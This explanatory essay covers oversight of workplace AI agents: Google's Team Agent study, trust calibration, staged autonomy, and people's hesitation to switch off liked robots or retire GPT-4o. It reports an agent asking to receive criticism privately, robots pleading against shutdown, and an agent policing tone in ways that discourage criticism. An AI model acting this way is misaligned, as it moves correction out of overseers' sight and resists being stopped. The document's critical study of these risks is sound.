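Wiles and colleagues recommend that companies give every agent a human owner who is explicitly accountable for its work. They also want minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes decisions, and rules to keep reviewers from requesting further review instead of reading carefully. Wiles told HCAMag that "every agent is owned by a person" and that this person should be held responsible if the agent does something wrong. Kropp does not object to naming agents or putting them on organisation charts, as long as companies manage the change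 in behaviour that may follow.

The researchers did not test the remedy. The managers in the experiment already had to sign off the documents, and those in the subgroup still handed part of the responsibility to ALEX-3. An owner's specific responsibilities probably matter more than having an owner. If the head of finance officially owns an agent and a junior manager reviews its invoices, the manager can leave the errors to the owner as easily as to the agent. It would be safer to make each reviewer answerable for the documents they approve.

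An owner who takes the blame for every error also has a reason not to report errors. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* recommends giving staff safe ways to report near misses, and treating responsibility as a way to find out what went wrong rather than whom to punish. In practice, a company could hold reviewers accountable for opening and checking the work, but not penalise them for reporting a mistake that they or the agent made.

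Before changing its org charts, a company could test this by planting errors in the agent's drafts and printing the reviewer's name at the top of a random half, as the person answerable for any errors. If reviewers catch no more of the planted errors in the drafts that name them, lack of responsibility is probably not why they were missing them.

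## A friendly agent in more than twenty Google teams

Team Agent, which Qadri and colleagues studied at Google in 2026, sent its human colleagues more than 11,000 replies, whereas the managers who reviewed ALEX-3's documents never exchanged a message with it. Team Agent combined features that most experiments test separately. It kept one identity for months, remembered each team's work, and had instructions to be friendly and sociable so that people would treat it as a teammate. It was closer to a persistent, personable AI colleague than the AI in any of the experiments, but the study relies on interviews, and nobody counted the errors that people missed.

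### How the agent joined the teams

More than 20 teams of researchers, product staff and technical support staff used Team Agent over five months. The teams and the agent produced about 41,000 conversational turns in total. If 20 teams had used it for all five months, each would have received about five replies per working day.

Team Agent had its own account, so a team could give it the same access it would give a new colleague. It worked mainly in group chats, but also in documents, meetings, code repositories and bug trackers, sometimes on request and sometimes unprompted.

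| Kind of work | On request | Unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Bug tracking | Adds a comment to a bug | Files a bug after a discussion in chat |
| Scheduling | Sends documents ten minutes before a meeting | Schedules a meeting that the chat seems to call for |
| Communication | Summarises a thread someone missed | Suggests moving a digression out of the group chat |
| Information | Looks up how to deploy a project | Turns a brainstorming session into a project document |
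| Project monitoring | Writes up what a team learned from fixing a bug | Points out work that departs from earlier decisions |

Each team had its own copy of the agent with a separate memory, and every member signed a consent agreement first. An administrator chose which folders and bug lists the agent could open. Teams could hide an item from it by adding "#NoAgent" and revoke its access at any time by removing it from a chat or changing a document's permissions.

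These controls were less reassuring in practice. The agent was supposed to start private conversations only with people who had agreed to them, but one participant in Qadri and colleagues' study, P2, did not remember anyone on the team agreeing. Revoking access also doesn't undo past actions. When the agent made a series of edits to a shared document, the software gave people no easy way to find and reverse them.

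### What the interviews can show

In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams. Eleven of the users were software engineers. The researchers sought people with positive and negative views, so the "deeply polarized" experiences they report don't show how common each view was. Eight of the 17 had used the agent for a month or less, four of them for only a week. Only five had used it for four months or longer, which is closer to the time an attachment might take to form.

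Some of the authors developed the agent. A separate group of Google researchers designed the study and conducted and analysed the interviews. The developers saw only the findings and anonymised quotations. This protects against some bias, but the interviewers, developers and interviewees all worked for the same company, which was unusually keen on AI.

No comparison group used an impersonal version of the agent, so the interviews can't isolate the effect of its persona. The chat logs could show whether people corrected the agent less often in the fifth month than in the first, but Qadri and colleagues relied on what users told them. Other field evidence from 2026 is also limited. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) followed four members of a scientific team from March to June as they adopted a custom agent workflow, but it examined coordination, not warmth.

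### Liking the agent and trusting it

P14's team gave its agent a name and female pronouns, and described it as having a "soul". P14 preferred a social manner to a "beep boop type thing" and showed affective trust, trusting the agent more because it seemed to understand the team as people. Other users found the friendliness false. P13 had never expected the agent to try to be a friend, and said no human personal assistant would send emojis to maintain the boss's self-esteem. P2 wanted an impersonal tool, and P1 did not want software to offer praise.

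For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534, of whom 802 rated the qualities they wanted in an AI. These workers, too, disagreed over whether AI should be warm, take the initiative or be responsible for outcomes. The same persona could therefore raise one reviewer's trust and lower another's, and a team's average score would hide both effects.

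P15 was fond of Team Agent but didn't fully trust it, comparing it to a puppy that was cute and full of potential but not yet trustworthy. P15 described using it in low-stakes "walled garden" situations. This is one person's account, but it shows that someone can be fond of an agent and still use it carefully.

P14 also had reasons to doubt the agent, which had tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs that an executive would not be expected to fix. Yet P14 was not very frustrated, because the technology was new and everyone was still learning. Qadri and colleagues emphasise ownership, though affection could also explain this patience. People who saw the agent as their team's own experiment were more forgiving than people who felt that someone had imposed it on them. Ownership does not depend on the agent's personality, since staff can feel it for a spreadsheet they built.

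People can treat an agent as a teammate without thinking highly of its work. Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Out of sync*, gave 17 student teams an AI teammate called Alex Ivy for short weekly chats over five weeks. In eight teams, chosen at random, it encouraged quiet members to contribute, and in the other nine it challenged quick agreement. Students with the encouraging version used more teammate-related words when they reflected on the sessions, but they rated it as less helpful every time, and some called it a "yes-man". Its warmth may have had little to do with the lower ratings, since the researchers had barred this version from proposing solutions or evaluating ideas.

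Students' ratings of helpfulness did not depend on how much they had trusted AI beforehand, but were higher in sessions where the agent wrote more. Nixon and colleagues call this calibration, although much of what an agent writes can be wrong.

### A request to take criticism offline

P8 described an engineering lead who told Team Agent, in a channel the whole team could read, to "stop talking". The agent replied privately that, "as a team member", it would appreciate getting such feedback offline. The message impressed the lead, who shared a screenshot with the group. P8 concluded that the agent "has a feeling".

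A human colleague might reasonably ask for this, because public criticism can be humiliating. With a shared agent, however, moving criticism into private messages would weaken oversight, because complaints in the channel warn everyone else that the agent has done something wrong. A lead who politely complied might not even have improved the agent's behaviour in the group, because the developers had kept private conversations out of the information it used there.

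Qadri and colleagues don't report that the lead complied, and the screenshot made the exchange more public. P8's reaction is more worrying, because people who think an agent has feelings have a reason to avoid criticising it. But P8 did not describe criticising the agent any less. Developers could avoid the problem by instructing an agent to accept corrections in the channel where people make them.

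Team Agent also commented on people's tone, because its developers wanted it to encourage healthy communication. It privately objected to a sarcastic joke by one of P7's teammates. P2 felt pressure to always be positive in case the agent complained, and P7 suspected that the team was using its chat less. Some participants moved sensitive conversations to chats without the agent. None of these reactions came from affection for the agent, and P2 disliked its social manner. An agent that comments on tone can therefore discourage blunt criticism, including criticism of its own work, even when people feel no warmth towards it.

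### Unanswered calls for help

Engineers often post a problem in a team chat and hope that a colleague will help. P4 noticed that when the agent reacted to such a post, the humans stayed silent "because they assume someone is handling it", although the agent wasn't helping. P4 called this a "bystander effect", psychologists' term for people's tendency to help less when others are present. P2 explained that colleagues use emojis to signal that they have noticed a message or dealt with a problem, so people waste effort working out what the agent's emoji means.

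The same thing could delay the correction of the agent's own errors. If someone asks the channel whether the figures in the agent's summary look right and the agent adds a thumbs-up, everyone else may assume that somebody has checked them. This could happen even if nobody likes or trusts the agent, because its sociable habit of reacting to messages is enough.

People may also check less attentively when a machine has checked first. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which an industrial robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three of four blocks, then missed five in the last. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

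Both groups inspected almost the entire surface of the boards and rated their effort as high, but those working after the robot noticed fewer defects. Practice may explain part of the difference, because the students working alone had to find every defect themselves in the first three blocks. The robot had no friendly persona, so affection is an unlikely explanation.

People don't always leave more of the work to an AI when it has a more prominent role. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) tested different ways of including an AI in discussions. Participants with stronger preferences reported less loafing when the AI joined a "roundtable" than when it had a peripheral role. Those with more flexible preferences reported no significant difference.

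Qadri and colleagues recommend visual markers that distinguish an agent's actions in chat from a person's. A team could also stop the agent from reacting to a request for help unless it is working on the problem, and have it name the person who will check the result.

### Corrections that leave no trace

When P14 told the agent to respond less often, it agreed, but P14 had "no idea where that updated in her memory". Users can easily mistake a cheerful "Sure" for a change in behaviour, and they may then stop looking for problems. An error message would probably have led them to try again.

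A memory that people can read, like Claude Tag's, would solve part of this problem. But a model may still fail to follow a note it has saved. It is more reliable to give the agent the same kind of task again and check the result. If a team shares the agent, somebody should do this before telling the others that the problem is fixed.

### Early errors and closer watching

Much of the evidence from Team Agent suggests distrust rather than overtrust, despite the agent's friendly persona. The agent cited old notes as if they were current and mistook differences between versions of a document for contradictions. Its unnecessary comments once took up a morning of many developers' time. It also shared a link to P4's unfinished poster before P4 wanted anyone to see it. P2 learned early "not to trust it" and began ignoring it, while P3 felt the need to watch its every action. P7 called it a "failing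 apprentice".

P3, who watches the agent closely, should catch more of its errors, although the watching may take as much time as the agent saves. P2, who ignores the agent, is unlikely to act on its wrong answers but is also unlikely to check its work. The agent can still file bugs and comment on documents that other people rely on.

The errors users described were also unusually visible, because they interrupted work or embarrassed somebody. A wrong date in a meeting summary might go unnoticed, so the same users could still have trusted the agent too much on tasks where errors are harder to spot. They may also not stay vigilant. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched agents more or less closely depending on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were.

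### Autonomy earned in stages

Several participants wanted the agent to earn its autonomy. P11 compared it to a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and more power after doing them well. P13 thought a team should trust the agent to follow instructions before allowing it to act unprompted. P16's team had already begun with low-stakes tasks in its own chat, where members could correct any mistakes. Qadri and colleagues recommend that teams set tight limits at first and relax them as the agent demonstrates competence.

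Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seem to choose to give it more autonomy over time. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

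Anthropic suggests that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent, stepping in when necessary instead of approving each action. That is plausible, but people who approve every action have less need to interrupt because they can refuse an action instead. Dissatisfied users may also have left long before their 750th session. The figures don't show whether experienced users caught more of the agent's errors.

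The comparison with a junior employee does not hold when an agent's abilities are uneven. P3 said that agents could be excellent at debugging and still get social norms wrong, a combination that is rare in people. P7 reported that Team Agent had found a fault in a way no human would have tried, but also cluttered documents with mistaken comments. A person who does easy tasks well is probably ready for slightly harder ones, but an agent may fail at something that looks easier than what it has already done.

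People nevertheless carry their trust from one task to another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) is the original analysis of the experiment with grammar, travel and picture questions. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions. Yet participants who rated its accuracy ten percentage points higher at the end of one task rated it about three points higher at the start of the next. Within each task, they changed their ratings by only about half as much as the evidence justified. Some carry-over is reasonable when people believe they are using the same system, but it could lead a team to let an agent email customers because it is good at fixing code.

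Surprising failures may not make people more cautious, either. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that failed to draw one, three or five of ten diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing that a correct diagram would earn them 50 cents. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

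More failures reduced the average bid, from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. This drop was small compared with the fall in the expected reward, which would have gone from 45 cents to 25 if the tool had kept the same success rate. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their own ability may have kept bids low even after only one failure.

Earning autonomy in stages makes more sense if each kind of work has its own stages. A team could let Team Agent file bugs unprompted once it had a good record on them, while still requiring approval for it to create documents. But to be 95% confident that an agent makes errors in fewer than 5% of cases, a team needs to check 59 outputs and find no errors, which comes to 295 outputs for the five kinds of work in the table. At five replies per working day, this would take about 12 weeks, even if the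 replies were evenly divided among the five kinds and the team checked every one. A new model or new instructions could then make the record out of date, and Team Agent's developers were still improving it during the deployment.

The early stages depend on people approving the agent's actions, and those approvals may mean little. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if people approve proposals as a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy allows. It suggests measuring how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice harmless planted errors. A maker can also skip the stages altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes replacing most human approvals with an automated check after testers caught few dangerous commands, and fewer as sessions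 lengthened.

Affection could also influence the decision to give an agent more freedom. P14's team and P2 might disagree about whether the same record justified it. A team should therefore agree on the standard in advance, including the error rate at which the agent goes back a stage. It should also name the person who will make the decision, so that responsibility doesn't drift as it did with ALEX-3.

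### Personas chosen by teams

Because people disagreed so strongly about the agent's friendliness, Qadri and colleagues recommend letting each team define its persona, so P14's team could have a sociable agent and another team an impersonal one. But members of the same team may disagree, and the person who dislikes emojis would still have to read them. A team may also choose the persona its members find easiest to trust, which may not be the one that helps them notice errors.

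There is little evidence on whether choosing a persona increases trust. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) reports that average trust scores rose by 0.28 points after people used a chatbot whose personality they could adjust. However, the first score measured trust in AI generally and the second trust in that chatbot, so the increase may have nothing to do with the adjustments. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026) speculates that people could mistake customisation for a sign of reliability, though some of its participants insisted their customised AI was still only a tool.

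People who are close to an agent may also let it influence its own settings. In *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, one user's companion called her instructions too controlling, and she deleted much of them. She still reserved the right to intervene when it made errors using tools or updating its memory. Another user let her companion order takeaway food but required it to ask for final confirmation. She said her limits depended on how controllable the technology was, not on how close she felt to the companion.

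A company could similarly separate an agent's manner from the behaviour that affects oversight. Each team could choose the agent's name, its sense of humour and how much it chats. The company would decide how the agent responds to corrections, when it may react to requests for help, and which actions need approval.

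## Switching off or replacing a machine that people like

Limits on an agent only work if somebody enforces them, which may mean switching the agent off or replacing it. People who are fond of a machine might put off doing so even after noticing its errors. The experiments that test this most directly used robots that participants had known for about ten minutes. Evidence from longer relationships comes from interviews with soldiers who used bomb-disposal robots, and from the protests after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

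### Hesitating over an agreeable robot

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) timed how long people took to switch off a robot they had just played with. Each participant played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre-tall robot with a movable face. It gave some participants good suggestions and others poor ones. Separately, it was either agreeable, asking politely whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn.

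Participants knew from the start that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter gave the instruction by walkie-talkie, every version of the robot pleaded to stay on. Participants switched it off by turning a dial, which gradually slowed its speech. Nobody pressed them if they hesitated.

All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. The table shows how long they took on average.

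| Robot's suggestions | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 11.8 seconds (11 people) | 17.7 seconds (11 people) |
| Good | 15.3 seconds (8 people) | 34.5 seconds (8 people) |

With the rows combined, people took about 25 seconds to switch off the agreeable robot and 13 seconds to switch off the disagreeable one. They also took longer when the robot's suggestions were good, even though they enjoyed the game less with that version, so their hesitation didn't simply reflect how much they enjoyed the robot's company. Bartneck and colleagues think the clever, agreeable robot seemed more alive.

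They urge "great care" with these results because the groups were small. They recruited 49 people but left out 11, seven of them because a software fault kept repeating the same puzzle. Times in the slowest group varied widely, so two or three people could account for much of its average. The measured times also included the robot's pleading, and some participants may have let an agreeable robot finish only out of politeness.

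### Rapport or the objection itself

Because the robot always pleaded, the experiment could not show how much the pleading mattered. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, varied whether the robot pleaded. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week and answering questions about their preferences. In the social version, Nao told jokes and talked about itself, claiming for instance that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. In the functional version, it only confirmed each answer.

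A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." For about half of them, Nao objected, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared of the dark.

Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Whether the earlier conversation had been social or functional made no significant difference to this choice. Those who switched Nao off took an average of 10.0 seconds to do so after an objection and 4.7 seconds without one.

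| Earlier conversation | No objection | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 5.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Functional | 4.3 seconds | 14.4 seconds |

People hesitated longest when a purely functional robot suddenly objected. If rapport were the cause, the longest delay should have followed the social conversation. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional outburst from a robot that had shown no feelings surprised people, who then needed time to make sense of it, but the experiment did not test that explanation. The hesitation times also exclude everyone who refused, presumably the most reluctant people, so they are weaker evidence than the number of refusals.

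The social robot was more likeable, and people who liked it more felt more stress afterwards, but they took no longer to switch it off. The two experiments gave different results on whether a pleasant manner causes delay, and the later one was larger and began timing only after the robot had finished objecting. Together they give stronger evidence that the objection has an effect than that rapport does.

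Both robots pleaded, so the wording of the request may also explain why nobody refused in the first experiment and nearly a third did in the second. Bartneck's participants were told to switch the robot off, while Horstmann's were told they could choose. Three of the 14 who left Nao on said they did so because the choice was theirs, though more mentioned pity (eight) or not wanting to act against the robot's will (six). Leaving Nao on also did them no harm, whereas an agent that is emailing wrong prices to customers does more damage the longer it runs.

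People may view a robot's shutdown negatively even if the robot doesn't object. In *It was Tragic* (2025), participants interpreted a robot's standard shutdown movement in dramatically negative terms. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment by Őrsi and colleagues, in which people with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on.

Office agents seldom plead fear when someone tries to switch them off, but they can object in more reasonable ways, as Google's Team Agent did when an engineering lead told it to stop talking. An agent might answer a shutdown message with a list of its unfinished work, which is harder to dismiss than a plea because the list may be accurate. A stop button outside the chat would let people halt the agent before they read its list.

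### Bomb-disposal robots with names

Ten minutes is too short to form much of a bond. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 members of American military bomb-disposal teams, some of whom had used the same robot for months. The robots were remote-controlled, had no designed personality, and sometimes lost radio contact or spun in circles. One soldier said that if his team felt anything towards them, it was usually "anger and frustration".

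All the interviewees called the robots tools or machines, but many also treated them as more than that. Operators named robots Elly, Fido and Danielle, and one named his after himself. Some saw a robot as an extension of their own body, others as a team mascot or pet. Ben, an air force sergeant, described "a sense of loss" when a robot was destroyed, though far less than he would feel if a friend were wounded. After one explosion, colleagues put up a sign for the operator that read, "Why did you kill me?" Jed, a navy chief, remembered feeling angry and a little melancholy when a bomb destroyed his robot, but mostly glad that it hadn't been a person.

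Carpenter asked some of them whether danger to a robot affected their decisions. Brady, an army sergeant who used to coax the robot Elly with "C'mon honey", answered "yes and no". He would always risk a robot before a person, and he doubted he would miss any particular robot because the team had spares. But each robot had its quirks, and if he lost one after four months he would "have to learn a whole new robot". His reluctance was practical, even though he was plainly fond of Elly.

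Carpenter concludes that, according to the interviewees, danger to a robot did not affect their decisions, but she adds that the interviews contained less information on this than on other subjects. She later made a stronger claim in PBS's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield*: "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making." Her worry is reasonable, but the interviews don't establish it.

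Soldiers' accounts don't rule out the possibility that attachment to a robot affected their decisions, either. A soldier who had endangered a mission to spare a robot would have a strong reason not to mention it, because that would mean admitting a serious professional failure. Others may not have noticed the influence if it only led them to try one more approach before sending the robot in. Team records could help, for example by showing whether operators sent a spare on the riskiest jobs and kept their usual robot back. But operators might also have done this to protect the robot they could control best.

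The soldiers also had an unusually strong reason to set aside their attachment to a robot, because the alternative to losing it was often losing a colleague. A manager who delays switching off an agent rarely faces such serious consequences. The delay may lead to a few hundred incorrect invoices, which another department may have to deal with.

### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Many people used it daily for far longer than any experiment has lasted. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT twice.

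| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT |
| 8 August 2025 | Promised to restore GPT-4o for "Plus" subscribers |
| 12 August 2025 | Confirmed that all paying users had it back, and promised "plenty of notice" of any retirement |
| 29 January 2026 | Gave 15 days' notice of its retirement from ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired it from ChatGPT, with an exception for some organisations |
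| 3 April 2026 | Ended that exception |

The August dates come from OpenAI's release notes and posts by its chief executive, Sam Altman, as reproduced in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025). The exception let business and education customers keep using GPT-4o inside customised versions of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

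Altman wrote in August that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He also called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that users depended on in their workflows, as Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) reports. He told Platformer that few people had intense relationships with a model. In its January announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

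By January, according to the same announcement, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates its popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If the percentage applied to the 700 million weekly users that Willison mentions for August 2025, it would still be about 700,000 people.

The first removal of GPT-4o shows that users' objections can reverse a model's withdrawal within about a day. This matters for oversight because, days before GPT-5 launched, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), an analysis of 150 posts from the first two days, warns that attachment could lead makers to keep unsafe models running for fear of a backlash. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a similar warning, that a model tuned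 to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its retirement.

But OpenAI presented the change as a product upgrade, not an emergency, so its retreat doesn't show that it would have backed down if the change had been needed to fix a dangerous fault. In February it went ahead despite more protest than in August.

### Attachment, habit and the right to choose

People may want to keep an old system because they love it or because they know how to get good work out of it. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, tried to separate these motives in 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment, such as grief for a friend, and 13% described practical dependence, such as a disrupted workflow. About 6% did both, so nearly half of the posts about practical dependence also expressed attachment. One user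 called GPT-4o "my partner in my creative business", which could express attachment or practical dependence.

Wu's study covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a history of working together, and most of those also mentioned the relationship. Wu allowed up to two reasons per post and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, to sort them. The categories are also hard to tell apart, since someone who praises how well a model understood them may be describing a bond or a useful answer.

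Neither study can show how common attachment is among ordinary users, because people who didn't mind the change had no reason to use the hashtag. The posts Lai studied came from just 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief in public.

A third motive was resentment at having no say. In Lai's sample, 52% of posts with words such as "forced" also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. Posts with such words were no more likely than the others to express grief. There were only 31 of them, so the 52% figure is imprecise, but it suggests that the way a system is withdrawn provokes some of the opposition. A company could give its staff notice and a period with both systems when it replaces an agent for routine reasons, but not when the agent is leaking customer data.

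Time should help to separate habit from attachment. Brady would presumably have learned a new robot's quirks within weeks, and a practical preference for an old chatbot should fade once people can do the same work with the new one. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report from October, describes GPT-4o supporters still campaigning eight months after the model's retirement. One had proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that it would remain available without OpenAI having to run it. Attachment is a likely explanation, though some campaigners may still find GPT-4o better for their purposes, or object on principle.

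OpenAI responded by improving the personality of later models and letting users adjust how warm the models are. This may satisfy people who miss a friendly manner, but not those who think of the old model as an individual. One user in Lai's sample had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

### Stopping an agent at work

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people hesitate to stop or replace a language-model agent they work with. In the four-week British trial, participants felt more separation distress with warm versions of the AI, but the researchers ended the conversations, so they never had to decide to end them themselves.

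The delays in the robot experiments would rarely matter in an office. If an agent were sending customers 200 wrong emails an hour, the 23-second difference between Bartneck's fastest and slowest groups would let through one or two more. But if a manager who likes the agent waits until the next day to see whether it improves, and it keeps sending through an eight-hour shift, another 1,600 go out. An experiment should therefore give teams a warm or a neutral agent for several weeks, have it start making the same serious mistake in every team, and count how many times it makes the mistake before somebody stops it. Some of the agents should object to being stopped and others should stay silent, because the robot's objection had the largest effect in the Nao experiment.

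Bartneck's participants believed they were erasing the robot permanently. A persistent agent's memory may hold months of useful notes, so people have a practical reason to hesitate as well as a sentimental one. If stopping an agent only paused it and kept its memory, people might stop it sooner and decide later whether to delete it, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Removing a popular agent may not end its use. In February 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people recreating GPT-4o before its removal from ChatGPT. This was possible because OpenAI still offered the model to software developers through its programming interface. It is due to remain there until 14 January 2027, according to *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026). Employees could likewise recreate an agent their company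 has withdrawn, using personal accounts that nobody monitors. The company would need to remove the old agent from the team chat and also cut off its access to files and email.
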